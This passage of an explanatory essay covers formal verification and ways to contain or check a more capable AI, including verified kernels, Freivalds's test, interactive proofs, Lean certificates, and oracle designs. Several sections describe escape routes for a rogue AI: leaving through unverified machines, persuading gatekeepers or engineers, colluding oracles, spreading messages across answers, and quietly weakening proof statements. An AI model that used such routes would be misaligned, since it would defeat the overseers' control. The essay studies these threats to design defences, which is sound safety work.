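CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine instructions, also comes with a proof and has a similar record. Researchers who tested many C compilers reported 325 bugs. The ones in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no errors in the verified core. Since the mistakes were in what the proof left out, a capable adversary would presumably start there.

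### What the proof takes for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the gaps:

- **Hardware.** The processor has to behave as the developers' model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- **Hand-written machine code.** On ARM processors this is about 340 lines, which people have reviewed but not proved correct.
- **Start-up.** The proof begins once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state. About 1,200 lines of code run before that.
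- **Other devices.** Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. The system must either do without them or run them with verified software.
- **Timing.** A program may be able to infer something about another program from how long its own operations take, and the confidentiality proof does not cover this.

The engineers must also configure the system correctly. If they gave the camera program permission to write to the navigation program's memory, the kernel would allow it. A system like the quadcopter's contains tens of thousands of objects and permissions, too many to set by hand, so the developers wrote tools that generate the settings and a proof that they match the intended design.

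Timing is the hardest of these to fix in software. Sison (2026) reports that some processors have no instruction to clear certain traces a program leaves behind, so some leaks to the next program cannot be closed. The integrity proof does not depend on timing, so a program could not use such a leak to overwrite another program's memory. But if it learned a secret key that way, it might be able to forge orders even though the integrity proof still held.

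The developers argue that a short list of assumptions is a strength because people can focus on checking a few specific items. That is fair for 340 lines of machine code, but less convincing for the assumption that the hardware works correctly, since a modern processor is far more complicated than seL4.

### Correct software that hits the obstacle

Even if every assumption holds, a proof shows only that software meets its specification. The difference between what was formally proved about a system and what people need from it is called the specification gap. Draper's attackers found such a gap in a HACMS ground vehicle. They could make the vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.

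As an example with invented numbers, suppose engineers prove that a vehicle's software always brakes at least 10 metres before an obstacle. A vehicle moving at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 10 metres per second, 10 metres is enough if the vehicle slows at 5 metres per second squared, as the engineers assumed. If it brakes 10 metres away but slows at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, even though the software did what the engineers proved it would do.

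The provers did not need to foresee attacks, but somebody had to foresee which requirements the software should meet. Some requirements are much easier to state correctly than others. "The camera program never changes this memory" is hard to get wrong because it concerns only the computer, whereas "the vehicle never hits anything" also depends on brakes, roads and sensors. HACMS got its best results by making safety depend on requirements about the computer alone wherever it could.

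### AI that finds flaws

AI has changed how much effort it takes to attack software and to prove it correct. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release generally. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

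The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, high and critical vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to 100 million dollars in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited library that several AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It expects that if models like this became widely available, people would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

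### AI that writes proofs

Proofs are also getting easier to produce. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model small enough to run on a company's own machines. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, while the best earlier result was 27.06 percent on a different selection of 340. The researchers kept the test proofs out of the training data but gave the model the relevant definitions and intermediate results. Much of the original labour went into working out those intermediate results, so the model did less than half of the work.

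General models still had trouble with this style of proof in early 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, from March, reports that two reasoning models recognised a theorem as part of seL4 and then misused one of the project's standard proof commands. Progress since then seems to have been quick. The software company Category Labs says a proof about transaction fees took its staff four person-weeks in July 2025, and estimates that it would now take less than one because AI agents could do over 95 percent of the work.

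AI may help even more with upkeep. Tweag (2026) explains that a small change to a program can require repairs to many proofs, and that these repairs are one of the biggest burdens of verified software. An agent can do this tedious work across hundreds of files.

People still have to read the specification. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* warns that agents can produce far more than humans can review, and that somebody must check that the agents proved what people intended. Topos Institute's *APAS-VERUS* (2026) likewise describes human review as the new bottleneck. A proof checker rejects a false proof from an untrusted AI, but it accepts a correct proof of a statement that the AI has quietly made too weak.

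### Who gains

More systems now use verified software than when HACMS ended. Abstracts for the annual seL4 summit (seL4, 2026) describe ten years of work with the kernel at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, including real deployments. They also describe satellite software from a US Air Force laboratory and a robot that police and soldiers can throw into a building. The draft European security standard for operating systems now includes formal verification among its accepted measures.

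On an optimistic reading, defenders eventually win because flaws run out. They can search their own code before releasing it, as curl's experience suggests, and replace the most critical parts with verified ones. A proof that took years in 2009 may soon take weeks, and once code is verified, it has no flaws left for a better attacker to find.

On the pessimistic reading, almost everything people depend on will stay unverified for a long time. astrangeattractor points out in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* that COBOL, an old programming language, lacks proper proof tools, and that the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified. Defenders must specify, replace and test whole systems to stop attackers who need only one flaw in one component. A keynote speaker at the summit warned that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

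Both readings are probably right, but for different software and different periods. Faster attacks will matter more in the next few years, because companies cannot replace old systems as quickly as a model can examine them. Defenders already have the advantage in a few small, critical components.

The abstracts also show why success against ordinary criminals may not carry over to a rogue AI. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, argues that security aims to make an attack so expensive that adversaries go elsewhere. An AI trying to get out of a particular company's computers can't switch to another target, so it would look for an easier way out, such as through an unverified machine or an employee.

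A company also could not simply put a frontier model where the Red Team's software sat. Such models run on many processors at once, with accelerator chips that write directly to memory, so they would break at least two of the proof's conditions. A more realistic design would make a small verified computer the only connection between the AI's machines and everything else. The proof could then guarantee that nothing crossed except through the approved channel, but it could not rule out a message on that channel that would persuade an engineer to open another one.

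## Checking answers that one could not have found

After Weis factored RSA-896 with Claude's help, anyone could check the result with a single multiplication, without knowing how he had found it. A weak party can use a much stronger party's work in this way for more kinds of answer than one might expect. For some kinds, mathematicians have proved that any supplier, however clever, has at most a tiny chance of passing off a wrong answer.

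### Freivalds's test

Suppose a company asks an AI it does not trust to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers. To get an entry of the product AB, you pair a row of A with a column of B, multiply the pairs and add up the results. With a semicolon between rows, let

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], so AB = [19 22; 43 50].

The top left entry, for example, is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The AI returns C = [19 22; 43 51], which is wrong at the bottom right.

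In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check C without working out AB. Toss a coin for each column to get a random vector r of zeros and ones. Multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree. Here are all four possible vectors:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
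| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

The error is in the second column, so the test exposes it whenever the second coin gives a 1, which is half the time.

The test does at least this well on matrices of any size. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong anywhere, D has some entry d that is not zero, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

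d × r_j + (a sum that depends only on the other coins).

If the other coins are tossed first, then whatever their sum, the whole expression can be zero for at most one value of r_j, because its values at r_j = 0 and r_j = 1 differ by d. So at least one outcome of the last coin exposes the error, and the chance of missing it is at most one half. Over twenty rounds with fresh coins, the chance of missing it every time is at most 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

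This argument holds however intelligent the supplier is, as long as the supplier hands over C before anyone tosses the coins. An AI that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. The poker program Cepheus likewise depended on its next random choice staying secret.

A cheat that could submit a million wrong products would have about a 61 percent chance of getting at least one past twenty rounds of checking. But the checker will almost certainly catch the first one and can then stop dealing with that supplier. Another twenty rounds would also cut the risk for each product to less than one in a trillion. A chess player who draws 42 percent of games has no comparably easy way to improve those odds.

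### How much cheaper checking is

Each round takes about n² steps for n × n matrices. Multiplying by a vector of zeros and ones needs only additions, so only the step from Br to A(Br) needs multiplications. When n is 1,000, twenty rounds of checking take 20 million multiplications, while the school method of multiplying the matrices takes n³, or a billion.

Until recently, this advantage could have turned out to be temporary. Faster methods of multiplying matrices had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In that case, multiplying would have taken hardly more computation than checking the result, at least as measured by the exponent.

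In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that any faster method would let one repeatedly compress a certain kind of network, which tests whether the words in a list are all different, until it was smaller than a separate theorem allows. In October OpenAI had published the other half of the result, a method that reaches 9/4. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, later wrote the method out explicitly.

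So for this task, there is now a proof that checking takes less work than doing, though the gap it guarantees is modest. It shows only that multiplying takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, and twenty rounds of checking take fewer than that only when n is above 2.56 million. Checking is faster if r is filled with random whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. By the same argument, at most one value of r_j then hides the error, so one round is as reliable as twenty of the earlier ones. That round takes about 3n² multiplications, which is below the guaranteed minimum for multiplying once n is above roughly 1,296.

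### Questioning a prover who may lie

In Freivalds's test the supplier only gives one answer. A checker who can also ask questions can check much more. In such an exchange, called an interactive proof, the supplier is the prover and has unlimited computing power. The checker is the verifier, who can toss coins but can take only a number of steps that grows as some fixed power of the question's length.

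A good exchange must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also have soundness, which means that if the claim is false, then for every possible prover,

Pr(the verifier accepts) ≤ ε,

where ε is some small, known number. "Every possible prover" includes provers who use strategies that no human could have thought of.

Suppose Alice tells Bob, who is colour-blind, that she has given him one red ball and one green ball that are otherwise identical. Bob puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Alice can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore convince Bob that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference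 himself.

This example also shows how a sound method can fail in practice. If Bob's shoulders move differently when he swaps the balls, an observant enough liar will guess right every time. The theorem holds only if the coin stays hidden, and a more capable adversary is better at finding ways to discover how it landed. A short program that exchanges numbers has far fewer ways to reveal this when it acts as the verifier, and it isn't susceptible to charm.

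Most of the power of interactive proofs comes from a way of checking huge sums. As a small example, let g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 1, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four possible values of g are 1, 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. Suppose a dishonest prover says the sum is 10.

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 5x + 2, but at x = 0 and x = 1 its values add up to 9. To support the lie, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 6x + 2, whose values add up to 10.
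2. The verifier picks a random x between 0 and 999, say 7. The false formula gives 44 where the truth is 37. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 44.
3. The verifier asks for g(7, y) as a formula in y. The truth is 7y + 15, but the prover needs values that add up to 44 and sends 14y + 15.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 57. The verifier works out g(7, 3) directly, gets 36 and rejects the claim.

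Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round a cheating prover avoids detection only if the random number is the crossing point. The chance of this over both rounds is at most 2 in 1,000, and choosing the random numbers from a wider range makes it smaller. The method isn't worth the effort for two variables, but with 100 variables the sum has about 10^30 terms and the exchange still takes only 100 rounds.

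Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions whose answers a verifier can check through such an exchange. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows as a fixed power of the question's length. One example comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A computer can work out which player wins a given position with perfect play by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory, though this may take longer than the age of the universe.

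A prover who knew the winner could therefore convince a verifier running on an ordinary laptop. KataGo put its chance of winning at above 99 percent shortly before it lost. A verifier in Shamir's sense would give no weight to such an estimate and would rely only on the prover's answers to questions that a liar would probably fail.

Shamir's theorem protects the verifier from lies, but an honest prover may have to do an astronomical amount of computation to prove a true statement. A real superintelligence would have finite computers, so it might know something important and be unable to prove it to us. We would then have to either ignore good advice or trust it without proof.

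### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematicians now use a much simpler kind of checking every day. They write formal proofs, in widely used languages such as Lean, where each step is so basic that a computer can check it mechanically. The check works the same way whether a person, an honest AI or a dishonest one wrote the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced several major results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Roughly, the conjecture says that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a brief time, so its focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained the proof for all dimensions on 18 October and a Lean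 version the next day.

Other formal proofs are far too long for anyone to read. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It had problems that he later believed he had fixed, and it grew to more than 500 pages. A formal version settled the matter in November 2026. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof so long that no human had fully understood it, and found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

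The results OpenAI published on 6 October allow a rough comparison of checked and unchecked work. They covered 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of them, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Maier notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts, which contained a sign error, had no formal versions. This is what one would expect if the checking works, though three is a small number.

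### What still needs trust

A reader of a formal proof has to trust the checker and understand the statement it checked. A checker can be short enough to read in an afternoon. One for Metamath, another formal language, has 300 lines. People can also run several checkers. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding part of the matrix multiplication proof and running it through two checkers, one written in C++ and one in Rust. A false proof would have had to exploit a flaw in each. An adversary might still tamper with the computers that run the checkers, so it makes sense to use separate machines that the AI cannot reach.

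The statement is harder to get right. Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If somebody forgets the word "positive" when writing it in Lean, then x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 is a solution, and an AI can refute the miswritten statement with a one-line proof that Lean would correctly accept.

Less obvious differences occur in real work. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication covers methods that use division, but Maier found that the Lean statement allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. This makes little difference to the exponent, because people already knew how to remove divisions in most cases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a larger difference. Lean accepted a single counterexample to a conjecture about four-dimensional spheres,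 while the six papers published with it state that there are infinitely many.

Readers can find such differences because statements are much shorter than proofs. For another release, from the summer of 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that checking the translation requires reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. A tool called Comparator then confirms that the proof establishes exactly the given statement and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The AI may write everything except the statement and the checker. This division of labour suits mathematics, where experts mostly agree on what a statement means.

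### Running only what carries a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to apply this division of labour to all powerful AI. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets some requirement and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the proof-checker. People would write the requirement, with AI helping them notice what they left out.

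They would build the checker into hardware. AI chips would run only programs that come with a suitable proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would carry out only orders that come with one. In their example, a terrorist group with a capable AI would have to get past such a check when designing a virus, when ordering its DNA and when releasing it from drones. The checks would go first into nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then into the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

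Today's AI models are neural networks, large tables of learned numbers whose workings are too messy to prove much about. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software with a proof, and much of their plan depends on this step. They acknowledge that an AI may need to be about as capable as a human before it can explain itself this well, and that this may be too late.

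David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof can show that an unacceptable effect is improbable, for instance that its chance is below one in a million, instead of ruling it out completely.

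A system can lack a proof of absolute safety and still be safe in practice. An attacker could break AES by guessing the key, for example, but the chance of guessing a 128-bit key is negligible. Tegmark and Omohundro, who call their approach the only path to controllable AI, argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This argument ignores how unlikely the AI may be to find it. They are right, though, that such chances are very hard to estimate when the adversary is more capable than anyone who has tested the system.

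### Describing the world and what people want

The strongest objection is that the requirement to be proved is hard to specify. A theorem about whole numbers needs no facts about the world, but "this AI will not harm people" needs a model of the world and a definition of harm, and there is no agreed version of either. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof rests on a model of physics that people may later revise.

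Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people can start with requirements that are easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct". People can first specify that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials, that a private message stays private, or that nobody can steal cryptocurrency by exploiting a flaw in the code. For AI products, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine society agreeing on standards as it does for medicines.

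The easier requirements are worth proving, as the helicopter software showed, and they would also protect people against human criminals. But they leave a specification gap. An AI that talks an employee into handing over a password has valid credentials, so a system proven to admit only users with valid credentials would still let it in. Agreed standards would settle who decides what an AI may do, but somebody would still have to write that decision as mathematics.

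Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this problem for the model of the world by making the model deliberately cautious. Suppose engineers are unsure how well a vehicle brakes. They can prove that it stops in time for every deceleration from 2 to 8 metres per second squared. At the lowest deceleration, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10²/(2 × 2), or 25 metres, to stop, so it has to start braking at least that far from an obstacle. The engineers don't need to know the true deceleration, as long as it lies within the range.

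This kind of caution works for quantities that somebody has thought to include. It helps much less with defining harm, because people disagree about what counts as harm and not just about the numbers. Even proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would require a trustworthy model of the human body, and proving that a superintelligence serves human interests would require a specification far beyond any that people know how to write.

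### The argument from computability

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues from a theorem that containment is impossible in principle. If the argument is correct, there is a mathematical proof of futility, at least for containment.

The starting point is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction would be wrong.

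Now suppose somebody had a procedure, Harm, that could tell whether any given program will harm people. Take any program T with input I, and build a new program:

1. Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. When T stops, do something harmful.

The new program harms people exactly when T stops. Applying Harm to it would reveal whether T stops, and doing this for every T would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

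The proof is correct. Real computers have finite memory, but this hardly matters for stopping a superintelligence. A machine with just 300 bits of memory can be in more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, too many for a checker to go through.

But the theorem rules out only a procedure that judges every program correctly, which a guard does not need. The guard can require a proof that a program is harmless and run the program only if the proof checks out. A building inspector can similarly reject any bridge whose builder has not supplied the calculations, without being able to judge every possible bridge. Checking a given proof always takes a finite time, so the guard always reaches a decision. It will refuse some harmless programs, including some that nobody can prove harmless, but it will never run a harmful one if the proof system is sound and the requirement correctly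 defines harm.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples similarly shows that people can settle particular cases of a problem even when no single method works for all of them. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general procedure can identify every busy beaver. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people had still not settled the behaviour of about 40 programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, finished settling every five-state program and confirmed the result with a proof checker.

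A guard can also avoid judging the program by making harmful operations unavailable to it. The second step of the construction needs such an operation, so that step becomes impossible. The security proofs of seL4, the helicopter's kernel, work this way.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they say that a superintelligence takes the state of the world as its input, and that people want it for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, which such restrictions would rule out. This is a serious argument, but it concerns usefulness and the difficulty of describing the world, and would be just as strong if the halting problem were solvable. The theorem applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people are confident, for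 practical purposes, that a phone app will not start a nuclear war, but doubt that the same confidence carries over to a superintelligence.

The theorem does give a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever builds an AI, since no general inspection can correctly sort every system into safe and dangerous. But requiring proofs today would rule out every frontier model. Companies could instead apply the rule to a model's answers. They could use an AI that has not been proved safe to search for theorems, matrix products or verified programs, and accept only the answers that pass a check. Those answers would be safe to rely on, but the company would still be running an untrusted AI on its computers, and people would still be reading what it sends them.

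## AI systems whose outputs are kept narrow

A company can check an AI's theorem without knowing how the rest of the AI's message will affect the person who reads it. One response is to restrict the messages. However capable the AI is, it can then act only through one narrow channel, so it lacks most of the options a harmful plan would need.

The best-known proposal for keeping an AI's outputs narrow is an oracle AI, which only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, because people act on them. In informal role-plays, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and, using only typed text, persuaded three of his five human gatekeepers to release it.

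Armstrong and O'Rourke (*Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, 2017) looked for designs that would be safe under very pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above everything else, and that at least one answer it could give would eventually get it released. If its answers are unrestricted, it will give that one. They propose either making it unable to give dangerous answers or ensuring that it gains nothing by giving them.

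### Choosing from a list

A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people wrote beforehand. If the list has N answers, the oracle's choice carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among eight companies carries three. A message of 100 letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits, because there are 27^100 such messages, or roughly 10^143. People can work out in advance what they would do after each of eight answers, but they can't do that for 10^143 possible messages.

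The short list also limits the risk, however intelligent the oracle is. Suppose the list has N answers, people would act on any of them, and choosing one uniformly at random would lead to disaster with probability p. An oracle that always picks the worst answer for the circumstances can raise that probability to at most N × p. With eight answers and a one-in-a-million risk from random choice, the risk from the oracle is at most eight in a million. For free text, N is so large that the formula guarantees nothing.

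A one-bit answer can still do enormous harm if a dangerous action depends on it. Suppose a government asks an oracle whether its radar shows a real missile attack, and launches its own missiles if the answer is yes. A coin toss would start a war half the time, and the oracle can raise that probability to 1. The number of bits limits how finely the oracle can choose among outcomes, but somebody still has to check that none of those outcomes is terrible.

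The count of possible messages must also include everything the oracle can vary. An oracle that answers yes or no, but can choose in which of 60 seconds to answer, has 120 possible messages, or almost seven bits. Its operators can close the timing channel by releasing the answer at a fixed time.

### Making the answers useful

A safe list is no use unless the oracle has a reason to pick the right answer from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example asks which company's shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company comes r-th out of N, the oracle's reward is

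R = (N − r) / (N − 1).

With five companies, it gets 1 for naming the best, 0.5 for the third and 0 for the last.

But investors may react to the answer. Suppose that without any announcement, shares in company A would rise by 10 percent, B by 8 and C by 3, and that being named adds 4 percentage points. If the oracle names A, A rises by 14 percent, more than B's 8. If it names B, B rises by 12 percent, more than A's 10. Both answers are correct, so the oracle gets the full reward for either and can choose between them on other grounds. If being named adds only 1 point, naming B raises it to 9 percent, still below A's 10, so A is the only correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions of this second kind, where announcing the answer does not change which answer is best.

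Some questions have no obvious right answer even afterwards. If a foundation asks an oracle which research project to fund and then funds only that one, it has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better the project it chose turned out. This costs twice as much, but the foundation can use whatever measure of "better" it likes.

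A longer series of questions brings back the original danger. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is harmless alone, but together they can form any of 1,024 messages, which people have not checked. If people can confirm the first half, reward the first oracle and switch it off before running the second, the two have no opportunity to collude. If people can only judge the whole answer, both oracles may do better by helping to deliver a message that frees them.

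A single oracle that cares about its long-run success can spread a message across many answers, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke require each oracle to care only about its next reward. Twenty yes-or-no answers a day add up to 7,300 bits in a year, enough for about 1,500 letters of text. A patient adversary could say a lot with that, although somebody would have to put the message together.

### How much ten bits are worth

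An AI system becomes less useful as its output channel narrows, and an experiment by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) gives some idea of how fast. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a weaker AI model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem and then asked the stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether its approach to an integral was correct. Haiku then revised its solution using the ten answers, or ten bits.

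*Text compression can help secure model weights* reports that the method closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between Haiku and Opus on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. The figures for the easier tests overstate Opus's contribution, because Haiku did nearly as well on them when it asked and answered its own questions. Opus's answers mattered more on the harder problems, which are the ones people would want a much more capable AI to solve.

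The post gives the example of finding the square root of 17 to six decimal places. Yes-or-no questions help little if the weaker model does not know how to compute it. Ten answers can single out only one of 1,024 possibilities, and there are a million six-place decimals between 4 and 5. Twenty answers would be enough if the weaker model thought of halving the range each time. In general, a narrow channel works best when the people or machines receiving its output can already list the possible answers, but a superintelligence would be most valuable for answers nobody would have listed.

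### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It works like this:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a price next month.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device that it cannot influence decides whether to erase the answer. Erasures are rare, say 1 in 100.
3. If the device does not erase the answer, the oracle is switched off with a reward of zero. Only then do people read what it wrote.
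4. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the true price F, compares it with the oracle's answer o, and gives a reward that is higher the closer o was.

A suitable reward is −(F − o)², where F is the actual price and o is the oracle's answer. Suppose the price will be 10 dollars with probability 40 percent and 20 dollars with probability 60 percent. If the oracle answers 16, the average, its expected squared error is 0.4 × 6² + 0.6 × 4², or 24. If it answers 20, the error is 0.4 × 10², or 40. The average always gives the lowest expected squared error, so the oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting it honestly.

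Suppose the oracle knows of an answer that would persuade any reader to set it free. If people read the answer, the oracle is already off and its reward is fixed at zero. If the device erases the answer, nobody reads it and it scores badly. The oracle therefore never gains by writing it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing what can affect what. The actual world, in which people read the answer, has no influence on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to manipulate that world.

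Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 with no prediction made 7.8 after a prediction of 6, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could predict 10.5, which would come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, and its error fell to zero only on predictions that were erased before anyone saw them. This is the intended behaviour, but such a simple network could not have manipulated anyone.

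A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its answer. This is inconvenient for an investor but well suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to act on the predictions and so make them false. If an ordinary oracle warns that a bridge will collapse and engineers close it in time, the oracle loses its reward because its prediction was wrong. A counterfactual oracle isn't penalized, because its reward depends only on cases in which the engineers never got the warning.

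The design is harder to use than it looks. People can ask only about things that an automatic system can score without their help. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment after an erasure. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. That rule would be hard to follow in an emergency. With one question a day and erasures 1 percent of the time, the oracle would get feedback fewer than four times a year.

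A more basic difficulty is that the argument for a counterfactual oracle rests on the oracle's incentives. Like Bostrom's scheme with the secret strings of numbers, it works only if the AI wants the reward that its designers chose. If training has given the oracle some other goal, it can write a long and persuasive letter like any other AI. A low-bandwidth oracle with bad goals may lie, but its answer to a single question must still come from the list. People could combine the two designs, but they would lose some usefulness from each restriction.

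### An agent whose concerns end with the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies similar reasoning to an AI that converses with a human operator. The operator sits with the AI's computer in a sealed room, reads its messages on a screen, and types replies and rewards. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and the AI gets zero reward for the remaining steps.

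The AI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. Suppose an episode has 60 steps, each worth up to 1 point. If the AI persuades the operator to leave after step 20 to do something for it outside, it gives up as many as 40 points. Nothing the operator does outside can recover them, because the rewards for that episode are already fixed. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to this AI, even if it knows everything, including exactly how to gain that power.

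Cohen and colleagues themselves found a gap in that argument. The computer stores the reward in its memory, and an AI that has never seen anyone tamper with this memory cannot tell whether its reward is the number the operator typed or the number the memory holds. If it believes the second, it might trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes the stored number. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the AI favour explanations that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Tracking both the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone, so the AI should eventually settle on an explanation in which outside events do not affect its current reward.

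Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in the limit if the penalty on memory is severe enough. The proof assumes that the memory claim is true, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the real world is among the possibilities the AI considers. It covers only what the AI eventually comes to believe, so it gives little assurance about the first few episodes. The algorithm is also impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times. It adapts AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and they hope that people will find practical versions.

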